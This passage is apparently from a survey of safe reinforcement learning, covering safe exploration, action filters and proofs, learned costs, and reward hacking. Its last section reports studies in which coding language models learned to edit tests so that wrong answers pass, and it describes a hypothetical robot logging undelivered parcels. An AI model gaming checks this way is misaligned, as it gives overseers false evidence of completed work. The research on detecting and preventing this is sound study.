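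Theorists have mostly avoided the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone periodically resets it. A less obvious way to avoid it is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. By that standard, an agent that has made an irreversible mistake does perfectly if all its remaining actions are equally bad. The remaining options are to give the agent enough knowledge in advance or to let it ask for help.

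### Why an agent that tries everything is doomed

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even the forgiving standard of *asymptotic optimality* is dangerous. An agent meets this standard if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually matches the best available from wherever it has ended up. The paper proves that such an agent will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to secure near-maximal reward for good.

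The core of the proof is a lemma they call "Try Everything":

1. Suppose the agent keeps meeting a certain situation but stops trying some course of action there after 20 attempts.
2. Imagine another environment, identical to the real one until the 21st attempt, after which every reward is maximal forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so its experience is the same in both.
3. In the imagined environment, the agent misses out on heaven forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. But the definition requires it to be optimal in every computable environment. It must therefore make the 21st attempt, and by the same argument it can never stop.

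If each attempt at a course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, that is about 0.7% after 500 attempts. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if opportunities to destroy itself stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who may not have a pen. A weaker standard, which requires the agent to be optimal only on average over time, leads to nearly the same result.

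The theorem gives no timetable, and it covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs can avoid the trap by giving up the guarantee. In one example, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. A new action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a one-half probability that the date never comes. At the start, trying the new action once is worth about 0.59, so the agent tries it. If it tries again at step 100 and fails, a further attempt is worth at most 0.46, and the agent never tries it again. It may miss the higher reward, but this seems reasonable when some experiments are fatal.

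### Letting a mentor do the exploring

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. Sometimes it hands control to a mentor, who might be a person, and learns from what the mentor does. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more.

Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor provably falls to zero, and its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If it kept deferring at a steady rate, it would have to learn an infinite amount. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses Mentee considers, and that rewards in the distant future count for little.

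In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Cohen and colleagues say that the guarantee covers only exploration, which is only as safe as the mentor. Mentee can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring, if it wrongly rates a fatal action as good.

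Plaut and colleagues address part of this weakness by making the agent ask for help whenever its situation is unfamiliar. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. If the agent has seen the mentor take that action in a sufficiently similar state, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer. They measure success by *regret*, the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. Regret therefore includes the lasting effects of the agent's earlier errors, and is enormous if the agent goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven.

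Their main assumption is *local generalisation*. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and π_m the mentor's policy. Then for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π_m(s)) − μ(s, π_m(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′)

for some constant L. In other words, copying what the mentor did in a nearby state is nearly as safe as copying what the mentor would do here. They make the same assumption about the transition probabilities. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

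Over T steps, with states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step and the rate of questions both fall toward zero. But they fall very slowly if n is large. Over a million steps, and ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 32,000 for n = 1, 530,000 for n = 10 and 930,000 for n = 100. A robot with a camera has far more than a hundred inputs, so the bound would allow it to ask at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure similarity between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one.

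### Starting from a policy that is already safe

A mentor has to be available throughout learning. Two methods from 2026 replace the mentor with a cautious policy that the designers supply at the start.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that aims to keep expected cost within a limit d in every training episode. It starts from a conservative policy, trained in a simulator or on old data, and learns a model of the dynamics, including how uncertain that model is. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the conservative policy. If the total is below d, the agent goes ahead; otherwise, the conservative policy takes over.

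Suppose the delivery robot has had no collisions so far and its limit is 0.1 expected collisions. Driving fast past the canteen and then switching to the careful policy would lead to at most 0.07, so the robot may do it. At lunchtime the estimate rises to 0.12, so the careful policy takes over. As the robot gathers data, its uncertainty shrinks and the pessimistic estimates come down, which lets it try more.

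The agent practises its exploratory policy inside the learned model, where crashes do no harm. A practice run ends as soon as the conservative policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected, so it learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely collect more. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the limit in every episode and its average performance approaches the optimum. They assume that the dynamics are smooth, that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and that the conservative policy is safe under every model the agent initially considers plausible.

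SOOPER met its constraints in all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres, it earned about twice the reward of its starting policy and met the constraint throughout training. These experiments support the idea, including on hardware, but the method resets the agent between episodes. Wendl and colleagues leave open the problem of learning without resets, where irreversible mistakes matter most.

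Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, go further and try to keep the agent out of unsafe states altogether. The agent gathers data only with a randomised behaviour policy that, by assumption, never leaves a safe set. This causes a new difficulty: the agent never sees anything bad happen, so its data don't mark dangerous actions as dangerous, and it may overestimate their value. Lim and colleagues therefore penalise differences from the behaviour policy. The resulting policy is

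π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

where π_b is a slightly smoothed version of the behaviour policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An action that the behaviour policy hardly ever takes stays improbable unless its estimated value is very high. It doesn't become impossible, because the smoothing gives every action some probability.

In the cart-pole task with a few discrete actions, the method learned an optimal policy from a mediocre behaviour policy. It performed poorly with continuous actions and a behaviour policy estimated from a dataset. Lim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated behaviour policy and describe it as a trade-off between safety and performance. They call the assumption of a safe set "primarily conceptual" because it is hard to ensure in complex environments.

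### Does safe exploration mean avoiding accidents?

All these methods try to prevent mistakes during learning, but it is not obvious what counts as a mistake. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Evan Hubinger criticised the idea that safe exploration is about an agent not making "an accidental mistake". His post originally said that another researcher, Rohin Shah, thought this was the best definition. Shah replied, "I definitely was not arguing that." He had been reporting how machine learning researchers use the term, and he did not want people in AI safety to give it a conflicting meaning. Hubinger corrected the post.

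Hubinger objects that "accidental" depends on the point of view. For an engineer, every unintended failure is an accident, so the term covers most of AI safety. For the agent, an accident is a failure that it didn't intend, which makes sense only if it has goals of its own. Preventing such failures would then only make it better at pursuing those goals, whatever they are. If the reward function is the standard, any behaviour with a very low reward would be an accident, including every failure to cope with new conditions.

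Shah agrees that the engineer's definition makes little sense for very powerful AI systems, but he defends it for current systems. A typical aim for these is to train a self-driving car without any collisions, and engineers can use what they know to guide the training.

Hubinger prefers to define safe exploration as improving exploration across episodes. A robot that looks round a corner to check that its route is clear is exploring within an episode, and ordinary reward maximisation encourages this because the information is useful immediately. A robot that tries an unknown corridor so that later shifts go better is exploring across episodes. Designers have to add an incentive for this, which can conflict with performance in the current episode. Shah asked for a case in which improving this kind of exploration differs from preventing accidental mistakes. Hubinger offered none, saying that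 "accidental mistake" has too many possible meanings, so the dispute makes little practical difference for existing algorithms. Aray, a commenter who had worked on Safety Gym, expected the boundary between episodes to disappear eventually, and Hubinger accepted that the post may have drawn the distinction too sharply.

The exchange matters more for cost limits, on which Ray and colleagues want to base safe exploration. Hubinger generally counts such constraints as part of the objective, "only specified slightly differently". On this view, a limit on collisions is mostly a way to specify what the designer wants, and it belongs to safe exploration only to the extent that it restrains exploration during training. This seems right for the robot's limit of 0.1 collisions per shift, which applies equally after the robot stops learning.

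Hubinger also distinguishes exploration that makes an agent better at its current goal from exploration that would correct the goal. Suppose every parcel in training went to the reception desk, and the robot learned to head for reception instead of the address on the label. It might explore to find shortcuts to reception, but to discover its error it would have to take a parcel to the third floor and see whether that earned a reward. Hubinger expects an agent with its own goal to explore only as far as this serves the goal, so the robot would have no reason to make the trip. It could still be δ-safe, since it can always get back from reception. A mentor could show it the right address, but Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help only when a situation looks unfamiliar, so it would not ask on its usual route to reception.

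## What can action filters and formal proofs guarantee?

The strongest guarantee in safe reinforcement learning is that the agent never enters a forbidden state, during or after training. A weaker guarantee keeps the probability of entering one within a stated limit. Both usually depend on an action filter, or shield, which checks each action before the agent carries it out.

### Why blocking forbidden states is too late

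Suppose the delivery robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking rate, so it needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m. A filter that only blocks contact with the wall would let the robot keep driving 1 m from the wall, when it can no longer stop in time.

The filter therefore has to keep the robot inside an *invariant set*. This is a set of permitted states in which the agent always has at least one action that keeps it in the set. If x is the distance to the wall, one such set for the robot is

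x ≥ v²/2

On the edge of this set, braking as hard as possible stops the robot exactly at the wall. The filter also needs a margin for the time between checks. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, a robot that holds its speed covers 0.2 m before the next check, so the filter must make it brake 2.2 m from the wall. A robot that accelerates at 1 m/s² would cover 0.205 m and then need 2.205 m to stop, so the filter must forbid accelerating within 2.41 m of the wall.

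The proof of safety is by induction. If the robot starts in the invariant set, and the filter allows only actions that keep it there, it is still in the set after one step, therefore after two, and so on. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* states the general condition that a filter may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. To check an action, the filter usually calculates a region that contains every state the action could lead to, given disturbances up to a known size. It accepts the action only if the whole region lies in the invariant set.

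Finding the set is hard. One exact method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes infeasible when more than about four numbers describe the state. Other methods scale better but can only represent sets of certain shapes.

### Three ways to correct an action

*Action masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Suppose the robot's policy gives braking a probability of 10%, coasting 30% and accelerating 60%. If accelerating is unsafe, the mask sets its probability to zero and rescales braking to 25% and coasting to 75%.

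With *action replacement*, the filter replaces any unsafe action the agent proposes. The substitute may be a random safe action or the output of a backup controller, such as full braking.

*Action projection* replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the robot selects an acceleration of 0.8 m/s² when only −0.5 m/s² or lower is safe, the filter applies −0.5 m/s².

A common way to calculate the limit for projection is a *control barrier function*. This is a function h that is zero on the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. For the braking robot, h = x − v²/2 works. The filter requires that

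dh/dt ≥ −κh

for some constant κ > 0. The robot may use up its margin h, but ever more slowly as the margin runs out. For the robot, dh/dt = −v(1 + a), where a is its acceleration, so with κ = 1 per second the condition becomes a ≤ h/v − 1. At 2 m/s, this permits an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 6 m from the wall and none at 4 m. At 3 m the robot must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, and at 2 m it must brake fully. The calculation is fast, but finding a suitable h is difficult, especially when obstacles move.

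Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as "after the alarm sounds, do not enter the lift until the all-clear". *Linear temporal logic* can express such rules with operators like "always" and "until". In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced a shield that enforces them. A program turns the formula into an automaton, whose state in this example records whether the alarm is active. The program then combines the automaton with a model of the environment to find which actions could make a violation unavoidable. The agent ranks several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if none qualifies. The time needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small worlds with discrete states.

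### How the three corrections compare

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares all three on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. The experiments used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and every filter used the same invariant set. No filtered agent ever violated the constraints. The table shows post-training results on the quadrotor task for three of the algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better.

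| Algorithm | Violation rate without filter | Reward without filter | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

Replacement earned the most reward on average over the five algorithms, but the best method differed by algorithm. The large gains for TD3 and continuous PPO are partly due to the task. The safe set surrounds the point where the quadrotor should hover, so a filter that keeps the quadrotor in that set also helps it hover. But a filter that keeps a delivery robot away from people would often slow it down.

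Subtracting a small penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened improved the results further. With projection, the penalty cut the share of steps on which the filter corrected discrete PPO from 46% to 2%. But projection tends to leave the agent on the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain at the next step, and small rounding errors can make the calculation fail. A projection filter therefore needs a backup controller too.

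### Should the filter belong to the policy or the environment?

A designer can treat a projection filter as part of the environment, so that the agent learns about it only through its effects. The designer can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy, so that the learning algorithm calculates how the corrected action depends on the proposed one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best achievable return is the same either way. For algorithms such as A2C, which sample actions from the policy and estimate only the values of states, every update is also the same.

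The difference matters for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3, because of what Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*, where the filter turns different proposals into the same action. If the filter limits the robot's acceleration to at most −0.5, then proposals of 0, 0.5 and 1 all have the same result. If the best action is −0.8, an agent that proposes 0.5 gets the same result when it proposes slightly less, so it gets no signal to brake harder. With the filter in the policy, the calculated gradient in that direction is exactly zero. With the filter in the environment, the gradient is zero only if the value estimates are perfect, and errors in them can help the agent move out of the range where all proposals have the same result.

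They tested both designs with TD3 on four tasks, with seven training runs per setting. The remedies penalize the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. For the remedies, the table gives the mean return at the best of four penalty strengths. Where the filter is part of the policy, it gives the result for the better of two remedies.

| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | In environment, with penalty | In policy, with remedy |
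|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the environment worked better than putting it in the policy on three of the four tasks when no remedy was used. Adding a remedy usually made the policy version at least as good, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long. Scores varied a lot between runs, by about 20 points on the navigation task, so the smaller differences are not reliable.

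The number of corrections may matter more for safety than the return does. On the quadrotor task, the filter in the environment corrected the agent about 194 times per episode without a penalty and 46 times with the strongest penalty. A filtered agent can therefore be perfectly safe even though its own policy is unsafe. For example, a delivery robot might learn to drive at people because the filter always stops it, and would then hit somebody if the filter failed.

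### What the proof takes for granted

The proof for the braking robot is about a mathematical model. It applies to the real robot only if the model covers everything the robot may do, the sensors are accurate to within known limits, and the list of forbidden states is right.

If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.8 m/s², it needs 2.5 m to stop. A filter that assumes 1 m/s² would let it hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s. If the floor is dry but the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.3 m, the robot hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s. The usual solution is to plan for both errors at once and brake when the sensor reads 2.8 m. This restores the guarantee, but the robot has to drive more slowly wherever it can't see far ahead, and with too much caution it might not move at all.

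A filter can also check its own model during operation. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer built one with two monitors, one that determines which actions are safe and another that tests whether recent observations fit the model. A later version uses several candidate models and remains safe as long as one of them is correct throughout. But a monitor can only detect a mismatch after it occurs, so the warning comes too late if the first sign of a wet floor is that the robot fails to stop.

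A filter also can't stop people from running into a parked robot. Designers therefore often weaken the requirement to *passive safety*, which doesn't count collisions that the robot could not prevent. The proof then covers fewer collisions than the phrase "never collides" suggests. The list of forbidden states can also be incomplete. If it leaves out the vases, the filter will let the robot break them. The next section discusses such errors.

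### Learning the invariant set from data

When the dynamics are unknown, an agent can try to learn a safe set from experience. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) offers a probabilistic guarantee for such a set. From every state in the set, some policy keeps the agent inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

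Their algorithm starts with the set of all permitted states. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates the chance of staying inside the set from each state and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which is larger where data are scarce. It then removes every state whose reduced estimate is below 1 − ε, and repeats the process until there are no more states to remove. The result then has to be confirmed on a second, independent dataset, as in high-confidence policy improvement.

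The guarantee still depends on assumptions, though different ones. Transition probabilities must be weighted sums of features that the designer already knows, and the agent must start with a smaller set that is already safe. The policy that gathers the confirming data must be fixed in advance, so it can't use what the agent has since learned about danger. Small risks also add up. In Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample, each step is safe with probability 99.9%, but the chance of getting through 4,000 steps safely could be as low as 2%.

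Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each run lasted up to 4,000 steps.

| Learner | Runs with no violation, unshielded | Runs with no violation, shielded | Runs reaching the goal, unshielded | Runs reaching the goal, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
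| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Thirty runs without a failure are strong evidence that the shield helps, but they are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10% per run. The theorem's confidence level doesn't apply to the experiment, because the uncertainty margin was tuned by hand. The car's state has only two dimensions, position and velocity, which the algorithm divided into a grid of 6,000 cells. The number of cells in such a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

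### Arguing that the assumptions hold

No theorem can show that a floor is dry or that a simulator is realistic. Safety engineers handle such questions with an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing method to reinforcement learning. The result, AMLAS-RL, has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, planning the training data and tests, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence for the argument, and after a failure the team returns to an earlier stage. A separate team writes the verification plan and hides it from the developers so they can't train the agent to pass it.

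The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The verification team ran 500 general tests and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It also built a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 further runs and used formal methods to check whether that model met the requirements.

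| Measure | Required | General tests | Starts near the obstacle | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The formal model satisfied every requirement, but the system failed two of them in targeted tests. The model describes typical missions, so it can't rule out poor performance in rare but difficult situations. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should revise its training and test plans.

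The example has weaknesses. With 500 tests, a success rate of 60.8% could easily come from a vehicle whose true rate is below 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test results are given only as an average. The example also assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. An assurance case makes such gaps easier for a reviewer to find, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them.

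### Can the same proofs cover general AI?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for far more capable systems. In its design, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. These three parts correspond to the equations of motion, the rule against touching the wall, and the check on each action in the braking example.

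In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. The gravest threats from AI would work through human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail to prove much about them. The wet floor is a small example of the same problem, since the robot hit the wall even though the proof was valid.

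Defenders reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities, as a filter does when it assumes weak brakes, and it can bound the probability of harm instead of excluding harm altogether. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out a version of this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their method considers many hypotheses about the world and looks for a pessimistic one that is still plausible given the data. It blocks an action if harm is too likely under that hypothesis. The bound holds only if the true hypothesis is among those considered. Designers can include more hypotheses to make sure of this, but the method is then likely to block more actions that are useful. The central open question is whether any set of hypotheses is both broad enough to trust and narrow enough to permit useful work.

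The specification raises a similar problem, since nobody knows how to define "harm" mathematically. Supporters suggest starting with narrow properties, such as keeping a power grid's voltage within limits, and having AI systems draft specifications for people to review. Review is difficult even in small cases. For example, the formulas printed in the paper by Imrie and colleagues swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As printed, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and to arrive in at most 10%. The reported results show that the error is only in the text, but a verifier given these formulas would accept a vehicle that usually crashes.

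Since 2024, AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which makes the verifier more realistic. But better proofs don't show that a world model is accurate or that a specification captures what people want. In 2026, Markgraf and colleagues and Hashimoto and colleagues tested filters on simulated systems whose physical state is described by two to six numbers. These results are useful for machines with well-understood physics, but they are far from a world model for a general-purpose AI system.

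## What happens when the reward or cost function is wrong?

Every guarantee so far takes the reward, the costs and the list of forbidden states as given. Many researchers consider getting these right the hard part. They are concerned with alignment, the problem of making an agent do what its users intend.

Ray and colleagues, who want the field to adopt constrained learning, report the criticism that it is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Constrained learning needs a correct cost function as well as a correct reward function, and an error in either can make the agent unsafe. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also object in *Correlated Proxies* that although constraints can stop an agent from misbehaving, somebody has to specify them.

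Ray and colleagues give three replies. First, methods that learn a reward function from human data, for instance by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer, can learn a cost function in the same way. Second, prohibitions should transfer between tasks better than goals (see the section on cost limits). Third, dividing instructions into dos and don'ts should make learning easier, because an algorithm given the structure of a problem has fewer possibilities to search and needs less data. The second and third replies are conjectures. Safety Gym tests none of the three, because it supplies the cost functions ready-made.

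### Can an agent learn what to avoid?

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, trained agents that were given the reward and the cost limit but not the cost function. After each round of practice, an evaluator looked at segments of the agent's behaviour and marked a segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. A neural network learned from these labels to classify single steps as safe or unsafe, and a Lagrangian method used its output as the cost. To reduce the evaluator's work, they showed the evaluator only runs that contained enough unfamiliar states.

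In 7 of 11 benchmark environments, the agents achieved about 80% of the performance of the best agent that knew the true cost. In a task where a simulated robot drives to goals past obstacles, they earned a reward of 24.7, compared with 26.2 for the best agent that knew the true cost, and kept the cost at 35, below the limit of 40.

The method tends to treat some safe states as unsafe. Suppose a technician reviews ten-second clips of the delivery robot, and most collisions happen outside the canteen. Every step in a clip with a collision is labelled "unsafe", so the network may learn that merely standing near the canteen is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it, provided that the labels are correct and cover every state and action.

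However, the evaluator in these experiments was a script that read the true cost function. The experiments therefore show that an agent can recover a cost function from an evaluator that applies it perfectly. In the hardest tasks, the script had to label every step. Human evaluators make mistakes, and if the technician ignores the vases, the learned cost will omit them, as the handwritten one did.

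Agents can also learn from what experts avoid. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as inferring, from records of experts' behaviour, the implicit constraints they follow. If human couriers never take a short cut through the server room, the robot can infer that the room is off limits, but it cannot easily tell whether the couriers are forbidden to enter or are just in the habit of going another way.

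There is some evidence that learned constraints transfer to other robots and tasks. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that learned constraints from a simulated four-legged robot. The paper then applies those constraints to the same robot with two legs disabled, and to a simple wheeled robot with a different reward. Both reached expert-level performance with these constraints, but not with constraints from two rival methods. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) presents a method that splits demonstrations into a task reward and a leftover, task-independent penalty that robots can reuse with new objects.

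Chirra and colleagues took a cost learned on a simple robot and applied it to a four-legged robot doing the same task. On one task, the four-legged robot earned 2.0 with the transferred cost, compared with 2.7 with the true cost, and broke the constraint slightly less often. These results show that learned costs can transfer, but not that they transfer better than rewards, because they were compared with the true cost rather than with a transferred reward.

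The evidence on whether to separate reward feedback from safety feedback is mixed. Chirra and colleagues tested one baseline that merges the two into a single label, "good" or "bad", and a similar one that keeps them separate. On a task where a robot circles inside a boundary, the separate version broke the constraint on 11% of steps and the merged version on 35%. On a running task with a speed limit, the separate version broke the limit on 59% of steps. The merged version never broke it, but it hardly moved. Their own method also keeps the signals separate and beat both baselines, but it differs from them in other ways too.

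### A robot that logs parcels it has not delivered

The delivery robot earns its reward when the building's computer logs a parcel as delivered. If the computer logs a delivery whenever the robot scans a label at an office door, the robot can earn repeated rewards by scanning the same parcel at one door after another without dropping it off.

A real delivery takes 12 minutes and a false one takes 2, so in an eight-hour shift the robot can make 40 real deliveries or 240 false ones. It gradually learns to spend more time on false ones. Collisions become slightly rarer because the robot no longer has to approach anyone to hand over a parcel.

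| Share of shift spent on false deliveries | Parcels logged | Parcels delivered | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 0.080 |
| 25% | 90 | 30 | 0.075 |
| 50% | 140 | 20 | 0.070 |
| 100% | 240 | 0 | 0.060 |

All the guarantees in the earlier sections can hold throughout. The measured return rises at every update, so improvement is monotonic, and each update can be as small as the designer likes. The value estimates converge to the correct number of logged parcels. Expected collisions stay below the limit of 0.1, the robot can always return to its dock, and it never enters a forbidden state. The new policy would also pass the test used in high-confidence policy improvement, since that test compares policies by the same log.

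An error in the cost function can be just as harmful. If the cost function counts a collision only when something presses the robot's front bumper, the robot can stay within its collision limit by reversing into people.

### When is a reward function hackable?

The robot is an example of *reward hacking*: it scores well on the specified reward by behaviour that its designer did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward and J₂ the expected return under the specified one, which they call the *proxy*. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

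J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The first two rows of the robot's table show one such pair.

Their main result is that almost every proxy is hackable if the agent can choose its action probabilities freely. Two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

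J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which changes to these visit counts raise the return fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. The argument needs only one policy around which the agent can make small changes of every kind. It therefore still applies if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

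Skalse and colleagues mention constrained learning as a possible alternative to pure reward maximisation. But adding a cost limit rarely stops their theorem from applying. If one policy stays strictly below the limit, so do all policies close enough to it, which provides the range of allowed policies that the proof requires.

If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (worth 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). Whether a proxy is hackable can also depend on how much each room is worth. If the attic,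 bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

The definition is very strict, as the paper acknowledges. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank just two policies in opposite order, even if the difference is tiny and no agent would ever learn either policy. The theorem therefore shows that designers can almost never rule out reward hacking by inspecting the reward, but it does not predict how often hacking will happen.

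Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. It requires a base policy people already trust, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, the designer wants short journeys and rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic. In normal traffic, higher average speeds usually mean shorter journeys. But the trained cars block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves quickly while everyone else waits indefinitely.

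### Reward hacking in trained language models

Recent experiments mostly use language models that write code, because a program can score their work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) describes a setting much like the robot's. A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another that tests the solution, and it can edit both. The training reward depends almost entirely on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the arithmetic is right, but never give the model the result. They count it as reward hacking when the test passes but the answer is wrong.

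Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. In a repeat of the experiment, models first imitated 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. The models still hardly ever cheated after this step. Reinforcement learning then raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate to 96% of problems, while its rate of correct answers fell. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, went through the same training, and its cheating rate stayed near zero.

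The cheating also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues measured it on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. For one model, cheating accounted for 4% of the solutions that passed the visible tests before training and 41% afterwards.

Removing the cheating examples before training kept hacking near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems correctly. A penalty for passing the test with a wrong answer also reduced hacking and preserved performance, but it requires a way to detect edits to the files. A strict instruction not to modify the tests stopped the hacking, but the rate of correct answers fell to zero.

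*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) helps separate the effect of a faulty reward from the effect of reinforcement learning itself. It trained two models with the same recipe, using either ordinary coding tasks or tasks that were deliberately easy to hack, then tested them on problems that a model can pass only by cheating. One model cheated on 52% of these problems after training on the hackable tasks and 0.5% after training on the ordinary ones. For the other model, the rates were 13% and 6.4%.

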